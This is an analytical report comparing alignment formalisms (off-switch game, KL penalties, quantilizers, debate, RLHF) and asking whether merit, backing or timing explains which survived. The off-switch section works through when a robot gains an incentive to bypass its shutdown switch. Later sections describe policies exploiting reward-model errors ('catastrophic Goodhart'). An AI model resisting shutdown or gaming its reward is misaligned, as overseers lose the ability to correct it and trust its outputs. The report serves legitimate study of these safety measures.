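# Merit, institutional backing and timing as explanations of which alignment formalisms survived

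## What an alignment formalism is and what counts as survival

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. An alignment formalism is a mathematical definition, model or protocol meant to state or solve part of that problem. Examples include a term in a training objective and a game between a person and a machine whose best strategies researchers can work out on paper. Universities, AI companies and small non-profit institutes have produced many formalisms since about 2015. Companies routinely use a few of them to train language models. A handful of theorists still work on others, and some remain mainly as terms that people in the field recognise.

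One explanation for why some alignment formalisms survived and others didn't is that the survivors were better tools. Another is that they had organisations backing them and good timing. Neither explanation can be tested until "survived" is defined, because the word has several meanings and a formalism can survive in one sense but not in another.

### From a worry to a theorem

For years people argued informally about whether a capable machine might stop its operators from switching it off. Some held that a machine has no reason to resist unless somebody programs a survival instinct into it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly any goal gives it a reason, because a machine that is off cannot achieve the goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modeled the dispute as a small game.

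A robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to a human. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's payoff, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and then the human either allows the action (*U*) or presses the switch (0). The robot's incentive to wait is

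$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better of the other two moves.

Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance to *U* = 10 and a 40% chance to *U* = −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Δ is therefore 4, and the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. They also showed that this can fail when the human makes mistakes. If the robot is certain that *U* = 10 and the human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten,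 waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot has a reason to get around the switch.

So the question of whether the robot would resist has become whether Δ is positive, which depends on how uncertain the robot is and how reliable the human is. The theorem doesn't include a method for training a neural network to be uncertain in the right way, but a formalism doesn't have to include one.

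Other formalisms don't look like games. Logical induction is a standard for reasoning about mathematical statements that nobody has yet had time to prove or refute. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and presented it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), explains it through a stock market. Each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the share's price. The reasoner meets the standard if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy with a limited appetite for risk can make unlimited profits at those prices.

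Some alignment formalisms were first developed for other purposes. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) penalised a neural network for moving away from its original behaviour, so that it could learn to write better melodies and propose better drug-like molecules without forgetting what it had learned from data. Alignment researchers now call this a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Singular learning theory began in statistics, where *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 1999) used algebraic geometry to work out how efficiently neural networks and similar models learn. This report counts both as alignment formalisms because researchers later used them for alignment, whatever their inventors intended.

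### Three measures of survival

A formalism can survive through use in training real systems, through continued research, or through lasting vocabulary. The KL penalty plainly passes the test of use. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had shown people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, trained a network to predict which clip a person would prefer, and used that network's score as the agent's reward. Such a network is a reward model, and the whole procedure is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the method over to text and added the penalty from Jaques's work. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the system trains on

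$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \rho(y|x)\bigr]$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, ρ is the model it started from, and β sets the size of the charge. The charge keeps π within the range of text where the reward model's scores mean something. Six years later *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) still described the term as the usual addition when fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning. Despite its title, the paper proposes a reweighted version of the penalty and keeps the rest.

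Use can outlast the name, or do without it. In direct preference optimisation, a later training method, an engineer builds no separate reward model and adds no explicit penalty. Both are in the mathematics anyway, as the derivation in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes visible. The penalised objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

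Solving for the reward gives *r* = β log(π\*/ρ) + β log *Z*. Nobody can compute *Z* in practice, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a person prefers one to the other, so *Z* cancels. The training loss can then be written in terms of the two language models alone.

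Assistance games are a looser case of the same thing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines the alignment problem as a cooperative game in which human and robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that their own method could be seen as an instance of this framework in which the human can only state a preference. If so, every RLHF run is a very narrow assistance game, though nobody calls it one. This link deserves little weight, because a method can fit a framework without descending from it, and Christiano and colleagues also wrote that their algorithm followed the basic approach of earlier work by Riad Akrour and others on learning from preferences.

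Names also change for mundane reasons. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note that the 2017 paper researchers now cite as a founding text of RLHF used the term "preference-based" reinforcement learning. The label RLHF came later. Another label from that period, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, meant learning from feedback on only part of an agent's experience. That label has become rarer, though the survey treats the idea as part of RLHF.

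The opposite case is an idea that survives in the vocabulary but not in training, because people still cite it but do not use it. One example is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed. It picks at random from, say, the top 10% of a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, instead of picking the action with the highest expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the guarantee that the expected cost of relying on such a system is at most ten times that of relying on the ordinary distribution. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites later work by Taylor and others for the general idea of systems that optimise less strongly, but sets the idea aside because it would lose too much performance for the safety it adds.

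A formalism can also survive as a subject of continued research, though this shows very little about whether anyone trains a system with it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides between them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out how training by debate might support an argument that an AI research agent is safe to deploy, and lists problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became compelling. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues the theoretical work. Research on the off-switch game has continued too. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, replaced the rational human with one of limited rationality and again found that a machine will leave the switch alone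 only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

Use in training is the most concrete of the three measures. It is also the most awkward for comparing explanations, because the laboratories that do the training are among the backers whose influence is in dispute.

### Traits, backing and timing

Traits are properties of the formalism itself. The most important here are whether it is computable, whether researchers can measure its quantities, whether an approximate implementation still roughly works, and whether it fits trained neural networks. The KL penalty is easy to measure because the two language models already produce both probabilities in its formula. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines a learner that comes neither to avoid nor to seek interruption by its operator, and proves that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already meets the definition, which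 makes the formalism unusually easy to combine with existing methods.

Computable formalisms vary in how hard they are to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm for logical induction, but computability guarantees only that each step eventually finishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies in an assistance game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with hidden information. This is exponentially easier than the general problem of coordinating two such agents, but they warned that it can still be very hard.

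Backing is outside support, including money, staff and computing power. Money is the simplest kind, but it can also favour particular research directions. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million whose supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, has a list of alignment questions that leans towards debate and related methods. The fund attributes this to what its own teams and collaborators have worked on. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, had staff and computing power at OpenAI. The eight of them worked with a 774-million-parameter language model, and a contractor supplied 60,000 human judgments for each of their summarisation models.

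Acceptance at mainstream venues is a third kind of backing. Orseau, at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published at a peer-reviewed conference on uncertainty in AI. Infra-Bayesianism was published as a series of forum posts. The first, Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, warned readers that it was as demanding as a mathematics textbook. The last kind of backing is use in a product, as when OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF. A formalism need not gain all four kinds at once. Debate, for example, had the support of OpenAI's staff but first appeared as a preprint that no conference had accepted.

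Timing means whether the hardware, models and research fashions a formalism needs exist when it appears. Irving and colleagues wanted people to judge debates in ordinary language. Dialogue systems in 2018 were far too weak for this, so the team used pictures of handwritten digits instead. Two agents revealed single pixels to argue over which digit a picture showed, and a small classifier that saw only those pixels acted as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was a long way from the intended use.

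Iterated amplification faced the same obstacle. In this scheme, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the combined answer becomes training data for the next version. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the scheme on five toy algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written program in place of the person. They noted that realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model. A year later, Ziegler and colleagues were fine-tuning GPT-2.

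### Ten formalisms

| Formalism | What it is | Year | First authors' institution | First venue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward models | A network learns to predict which of two outputs a person prefers; its score becomes the reward | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | NIPS conference | Christiano and colleagues |
| KL penalties | A charge for moving away from a starting model | 2016 | Google Brain and MIT | ICML conference, 2017 | Jaques and colleagues |
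| Quantilizers | Random choice among the top fraction of ordinary actions | 2015 | MIRI | AAAI workshop, 2016 | MIRI |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides | 2018 | OpenAI | Preprint | Irving and colleagues |
| Iterated amplification | A person aided by copies of a model trains the next version of it | 2018 | OpenAI | Preprint | Christiano and colleagues |
| Assistance games | Human and robot share a reward that only the human knows | 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | NIPS conference | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
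| Safe interruptibility | A learner that comes neither to avoid nor to seek interruption | 2016 | Google DeepMind; Oxford and MIRI | UAI conference | Orseau and Armstrong |
| Logical induction | Probabilities for unproved statements that no efficient trader can exploit without limit | 2016 | MIRI | Preprint | Garrabrant and colleagues |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Learning and choice with sets of probability distributions, judged by the worst case | 2020 | MIRI | Forum posts | Diffractor |
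| Singular learning theory | Algebraic geometry applied to how neural networks and similar models learn | 1999 | Tokyo Institute of Technology | NIPS and ALT conferences | Watanabe |

The label "first" is used loosely in some cases. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced learning from preferences in 2011; the 2017 paper scaled it up to deep neural networks. Jaques and colleagues drew on KL control, an existing branch of control theory. Watanabe also published *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* in 1999. The affiliation given for infra-Bayesianism is that of Vanessa Kosoy, who originated most of the ideas and whom the podcast AXRP (2021) introduced as a research associate at MIRI.

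### The two explanations as counterfactual claims

Both explanations are claims about what would have happened if different institutions had worked on the formalisms in the table. For example, OpenAI and DeepMind might have taken up quantilizers in 2015 and spent years on them, while a small non-profit developed preference reward models and described them on a forum.

According to the trait explanation, the same tools would have survived under other backers. Preference reward models would have moved from the forum into training, perhaps a few years late, because they solved a problem that every developer of language models was going to have. A formalism would still have needed some support, such as money for human comparisons, but it would not have mattered much who provided it.

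The backing explanation says that other tools would have survived if they had received the same backing. If it had gone to quantilizers, for example, engineers would now be training systems with some descendant of them. The timing explanation similarly says that the same mathematics introduced at a different time would have had a different fate. The backing claim is stronger than "backing helped", which hardly anyone would deny. Even if preference reward models would have failed without OpenAI and DeepMind, it would not follow that quantilizers could have taken their place, since funding them might have produced nothing usable. The backing explanation therefore needs evidence that the successful tools depended on their backers, and also that the tools without backing would have succeeded with it.

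Some mixed views are more plausible than either pure one. Perhaps most formalisms lack the traits they need to survive, and backing determines which of the rest do. Or the answer might depend on how survival is measured. A large laboratory's support could be nearly indispensable for use in training, where computing power and human labels are expensive, but matter much less for continued research, which a few determined mathematicians can sustain.

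## The view that a formalism's own traits decided its fate

If the trait explanation is right, someone in 2018 who knew the mathematics of these formalisms, but nothing about who funded them, could have guessed fairly well which ones engineers would end up using. They would have picked the ones that ran on software developers already had, gave developers a number to watch, still roughly worked when implemented imperfectly, and fitted gradient descent. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly every neural network, changes the network's parameters a little at a time in whichever direction improves a score. Preference reward models and KL penalties have all four properties.

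### Why these traits should help under any backer

A large laboratory can use slower methods than a university group can, but some calculations are out of reach for both. The exact KL divergence between two language models is one of them, because it is a sum over every answer the models could give. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number of possible token sequences in its experiments at more than 10^2000. The KL penalty is still usable because a sample is good enough. The engineer draws an answer from the model in training, looks up the probability that each model gives it, and subtracts the logarithm of one probability from the logarithm of the other. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on refining language models after their initial training, does this in six short statements of code, which a student can run on a small model and OpenAI can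 run on a large one.

A formalism benefits from providing a number to monitor, because people who disagree about theory can still agree on whether a training run went well. According to Lambert, practitioners track the divergence during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. The divergence is useful for monitoring even when a team doesn't use it as a penalty. The log for one run in the lecture records it over about a million episodes with the penalty switched off (β = 0).

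Tolerance of approximation matters because almost nobody implements a formalism exactly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a training algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and scores each against the others. Its original version applied the KL penalty to each token separately. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that this omits part of the true gradient, because an early token also affects which later tokens the model is likely to produce. GRPO had become an attractive choice for large-scale training despite this flaw. A formalism whose value lies in a theorem can be much less tolerant of approximation, because a small departure from the theorem's conditions may remove the guarantee altogether.

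The penalty suits gradient descent because it is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so its gradient gives the direction in which to adjust them. A rule that accepts everything above some threshold and rejects everything below it gives no such direction. The penalty is also easy to try, because it only adds one term to an objective the engineer was already optimising, and easy to remove by setting β to zero.

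This view risks hindsight bias, because a list of traits drawn from the formalisms that survived will always fit them. A fairer test compares two formalisms that address the same problem, one that engineers adopted and one that they mostly didn't.

### Two ways to limit optimisation

The shared problem is Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks what people want stops doing so once a system optimises hard for it. A reward model is such a measure, and its highest-scoring answers may include some that are very good and some that merely exploit its mistakes. Limited optimisation means improving on ordinary behaviour without searching for the highest possible score.

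The KL penalty does this by making departures from the starting model costly. With *r*, ρ and π as before, the objective for a single prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = -\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Its exact solution, already met in direct preference optimisation, is a reweighted version of the starting model,

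$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, substitute *r*/β = log π\* − log ρ + log *Z* into the objective, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π\*. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference". It is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

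Suppose β is 0.5 and two answers, equally likely at the start, have rewards of 1 and 0. The odds of the better answer rise by a factor of e², to about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives it 88% of the time. The objective is then about 0.72. Always giving the better answer would increase both the reward and the penalty, for a total of 0.65, and staying at even odds would give 0.5. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 22,000 to 1. A developer can therefore move smoothly from nearly imitating the starting model to nearly maximising reward by lowering β.

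Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which samples from the best fraction *q* of a base distribution, reweights in a different way. Apart from an adjustment at the boundary, each surviving action becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before and every other action gets probability zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that everything else rests on: no action's probability ever rises by more than a factor of 1/*q*. If *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 is the harm that action *a* does, then

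$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \rho(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[c]$$

With *q* = 0.01, a disaster that the base distribution would cause once in 10,000 choices has at most a one-in-100 chance of happening. This bound holds even if nobody knows which action is the disaster or how the utility function goes wrong.

A quantilizer makes every action it can take 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its KL divergence from the base is ln(1/*q*), or about 4.6 for *q* = 0.01. With the same base and its one-in-10,000 disaster, another policy with a divergence of 4.6 can give the disaster a probability of about 57%. The penalised optimum does so if β is 0.5 and the reward model mistakenly scores the disaster 4.75 above all other actions, which it scores equally. The KL penalty limits only the average departure from the base, weighted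 by how often the new policy takes each action, while the quantilizer limits the departure for every action.

The quantilizer therefore looks like the better piece of mathematics on safety. This is a problem for the view that merit decided which formalisms survived, unless merit includes more than the quality of the theorem.

### Arrival by several routes

One argument for the KL penalty's merit is that several groups invented it separately. It would probably have appeared without any particular one of them, which is what we would expect if a formalism's own traits decided its fate.

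Jaques and colleagues borrowed their penalty from control theory. In reinforcement learning more broadly, John Schulman's 2015 trust-region method limited how far each update could move a system from its previous version. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which followed in 2017, had a variant with a KL penalty that, as Lambert describes it, doubled or halved β to keep the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues list further algorithms with KL constraints or penalties, and explain that these are used because a learner's estimates of which actions are good are reliable only near the behaviour that produced its data. The exponential reweighting is older than all of these methods and has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution of nineteenth-century physics, with β in the role of temperature.

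PPO limits the distance from a recent version of the system, while the RLHF penalty limits the distance from a fixed starting model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the two roles similar in spirit, which seems about right. The methods were not developed independently. Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty for language models from Jaques's work, and Alec Radford co-authored both the PPO paper and theirs. Ziegler's team adjusted β automatically during training, raising it when the divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when the divergence fell short. Their laboratory had published a version of the same technique two years earlier.

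The several routes to the KL penalty therefore show less than the number of papers suggests. They do show that people with no interest in alignment have also repeatedly needed to keep a learner close to a distribution that already works. If OpenAI had never trained a language model on human preferences, whoever did it first would have found KL penalties in the standard toolkit.

However, Carey notes that the quantilizer was also reinvented independently, by Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch in 2017, for planning with a learned model of the world. Their imperfect measure was a plan's estimated value, and sampling from the better ordinary plans protected the system from errors in its own model. Their paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Independent rediscovery may show that an idea addresses a real problem, but it evidently doesn't ensure that engineers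 will use it.

### Dropping the penalty

Adoption is weak evidence of merit, because developers copy successful laboratories. Their behavior once a tool no longer serves its original purpose is more informative. If developers keep tools because they are useful, they should drop the KL penalty where it no longer helps, however famous the laboratories that introduced it.

By 2025, developers had begun to train language models to reason by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. A program checks the answer, so there is no reward model whose mistakes the system could exploit. *DAPO* (2025), a widely cited recipe based on GRPO, has no KL penalty in its training objective, and *UloRL* (2025) followed it in leaving the penalty out for training on very long outputs. According to Lambert, reasoning recipes of the period often omitted the penalty to let the model learn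 more, and rewards that a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimisation. With a reliable checker, a model can move much further from its starting point before its scores stop reflecting the quality of its answers.

Published recipes from 2026 mostly continue the trend for agents, models that use tools over many steps. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 recipe removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert also helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

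The penalty is still part of the standard objective, though, where a learned reward model supplies the score, and the training library open-instruct applies it with β fixed at 0.05. Some reasoning recipes also kept it, including *iGRPO* (2026), which penalises each token for departing from a reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the penalty from GRPO caused training to collapse when the only reward came at the end of a task, with errors rising as training went on. In that experiment the penalty was on distance from the recent copy of the model that had generated the data, because training started from scratch and there was no earlier model to stay near.

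The large agent recipes show a similar shift in what the model must stay close to. When a task takes twenty or more turns, the copy of the model that generates the attempts can diverge from the copy being trained. Lambert describes this as the failure that now matters most, ahead of drift from the starting model. In TMax, instability grew once a task passed ten model turns and was absent below five. Newer methods therefore ignore individual tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. Engineers still limit the distance between distributions, but they measure it from a different reference point and often use no KL penalty.

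This is roughly what the trait explanation would predict. The penalty stayed where a learned reward model made it useful and became optional where a checker replaced the reward model. OpenAI's early endorsement did not prevent that change. Dropping the penalty was fairly safe because, according to work by Shenfeld and others that Lambert cites, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find solutions close to the original model even without one.

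But factors other than usefulness also matter. The recipe in *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because the developers had two H100 chips, which couldn't hold both the model in training and its reference copy in memory. They might well have kept it with a bigger budget. *UloRL* presents its omission as following *DAPO*, which suggests that abandoning a tool can spread by imitation just as adopting one can. The TMax team decided by reward, and a tool that made a system safer but lowered its performance could fail that test even if it worked as intended.

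Withdrawal also tests only half of the trait explanation. It indicates that developers drop well-backed tools that have stopped helping them, but not whether they adopt helpful tools that nobody backed. The quantilizer is the obvious case to examine for the second half.

### The stronger guarantee that laboratories passed over

Besides the 1/*q* bound, Taylor proved an optimality result. In Carey's version, the true value of an action is the reward the designer wrote down plus a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive, and ordinary behaviour loses at most *k* to it on average, then a quantilizer loses at most *k*/*q*, and no other strategy has a better worst case. The LessWrong forum post *when to use quantilization* ranks the idea among the best innovations in AI safety but says it "has received little attention". The post suggests that researchers weren't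 clear about which formal problem quantilization solves. A better-funded programme might have corrected that failure of explanation.

The penalised optimum also has a worst-case bound, but a weak one. If the reward model's scores span a range *R*, no answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(*R*/β). For scores spanning 10 points and β = 0.5, that factor is about 485 million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 limits the factor to 100. To match that with the same β, the scores would have to span no more than 2.3 points.

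The problem can be worse if the scores have no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as true value plus error, and consider error that is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, while delivering no more true value than that model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

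A policy can gain reward despite a KL penalty by making enormous errors slightly less rare. If the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*³, errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this to one in 100,000 gains at least 10 points of expected reward, because 10⁻⁵ times a million is 10. The KL divergence is roughly 10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹⁸), or 0.0003, so the penalty is tiny. If the chance of an error larger than *t* were e^(−*t*) instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10. The penalty works against light-tailed errors because extreme answers are then so improbable that making them even occasionally likely requires a large divergence.

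Whether this happens in practice depends on real reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would incur a divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is a poor trade. The catastrophe is therefore provably possible, but these two models showed little sign of it. But the theorem that the penalty is safe with light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of true value, and they probably aren't. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

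That conclusion weakens the simplest version of the merit explanation, in which laboratories chose the penalty because it solves the problem of bad rewards, but it doesn't automatically favour the quantilizer. The same paper proves that, under somewhat stronger conditions, selecting answers above a reward threshold also fails with heavy-tailed errors. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected answers falls back to that of the base distribution. A quantilizer with a very small *q* selects in nearly this way, so it would keep its cap on harm but lose the benefit that justified the risk.

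Defenders of the trait explanation can reply that a guarantee is only one kind of merit and ease of training is another. Considerable evidence supports this reply. An author responding to comments on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem. Choosing a quantilizer's settings is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and others, took up quantilization early but left open how an agent might set its own threshold as it learned. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, had an automatic controller for β in their first language-model experiments. Whether ease of training comes from the mathematics or from tools that earlier investment had built is a harder question, discussed later.

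Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI acknowledged when it announced the idea. If a system quantilizes each of *n* successive choices, the cap on harm becomes (1/*q*)ⁿ, so with *q* = 0.1 it reaches 100,000 after five choices. A language model that chose each token this way would have no meaningful guarantee by the end of a sentence, so it would have to quantilize whole answers.

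The strongest reason to prefer the KL penalty may be how quantilizers performed in practice. Carey tested them on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Carey ranked human demonstrations by the faulty reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a network to imitate them. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than systems that maximised the faulty reward. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the strictest quantilizer did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which the theory provided a guarantee. That guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's networks were fitted approximately to a sample of demonstrations.

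These networks were small and had between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task, so the results don't show how a language model would fare after years of work by a large team. Computation was also less of an obstacle than it might seem. *quantilal control for finite mdps*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for problems with a finite set of states and argues that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an explicit formula for the quantilizer's probabilities. Neither result shows how to fit a quantilizer to a neural network, but they rule out the claim that quantilizing was simply uncomputable.

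Language-model developers use a method close to quantilizing, called best-of-*n* sampling. A model writes, say, 100 answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A given bad answer can be chosen only if it is among the 100, and the chance of that is at most 100 times its original probability. This is the same cap on harm as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, and it needs no training, though each answer takes 100 times as much computation to produce. Lambert's course teaches a related method, rejection sampling, in which developers then train the model on the answers they kept. Later answers then take much less computation, but the exact guarantee is lost, since the trained network only approximates the selection, and each further round multiplies the permitted harm again.

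## The view that institutional backing and timing decided

Someone who credits backing could object that the quantilizer and the KL penalty never competed on equal terms. Carey tested quantilizers only with small networks, whereas OpenAI gave the KL penalty a team and a large language model, and other laboratories then refined it for years. If one of these laboratories had put the same effort into quantilizers, its engineers might have found a good way to train them. Some of the KL penalty's apparent advantages may therefore be results of the investment.

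### What backers provide

Institutional backing helps a formalism most simply by paying for staff and computing power. Experiments on large language models need both in amounts that few universities have, so a formalism that no laboratory takes up may never get a serious test. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, encourages its grantees to plan for bigger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for top researchers. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026.

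Money also pays for engineers, whose work can help later methods as well as the one they were hired to build. Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the team fine-tuning language models had to build a good deal of infrastructure before it could finish its first RLHF project in 2019, because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2. He points out that debate needs many of the same parts as RLHF, above all a way to learn a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive. Anyone who later wanted to train models by debate could reuse those parts, while researchers working on a less closely related formalism, such as infra-Bayesianism, could have reused far fewer.

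Calls for proposals influence researchers whom the funder doesn't employ. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funds safety research, published a list of questions for its Alignment Project that focused heavily on debate. The project warned applicants that the extra detail in some areas largely reflected its teams' past work and did not indicate importance. But a mathematician new to alignment, who needs ready-made problems, would still have found more of them about debate than about most other topics.

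UK AISI opened the fund in July 2025 (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited full proposals from 101 of the applicants and funded 60 projects. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total available for alignment research by then at £27 million, though this is not the amount the 60 projects received. About a fifth of the total, £5.6 million, came from OpenAI, whose announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, gives the figure as $7.5 million. A laboratory can thus support research directions that its own staff don't pursue.

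AISI showcases three of the 60 projects it funded, and only one is related to debate, the approach it had emphasised. That project, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, pairs a system that proposes hypotheses with another that checks them. A second applies the economics of incentives to AI systems, and a third develops a training algorithm whose results are easier to predict. These three are little evidence about the other 57, but they don't suggest that AISI simply funded its own agenda.

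Acceptance at a mainstream venue helps a formalism because conference papers count towards academic jobs, so students can work on it without hurting their job prospects. Debate gained this acceptance late. The 2018 paper was a preprint, and prominent experiments on debate between language models weren't presented at the ICML and NeurIPS conferences until 2024. Acceptance may have drawn in academics since then, but it can't explain how debate survived its first six years.

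A product can spread a method faster than a paper can, because competitors see that the method works and hire people who know how to use it. ChatGPT did this for RLHF, which might have spread anyway, but debate has had no comparable product.

### Selection for visible progress

Funders can also favour some formalisms without meaning to. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its overseers can't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. It is easy to see that Bob has produced something, but hard to measure whether it will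 help to make advanced AI safe. When this happens across a whole field, most researchers end up working on whatever is easy.

Wentworth thinks laboratories make a similar selection. In his example, the head of a company racing to build advanced AI consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is extremely hard and incompatible with racing, while the other has views that, read loosely, allow racing. The company adopts the second thinker's views, probably in a version that suits it even better. Individual researchers add to the effect, because when they meet a problem with no obvious starting point, they tend to turn back to an easier one and justify the choice afterwards.

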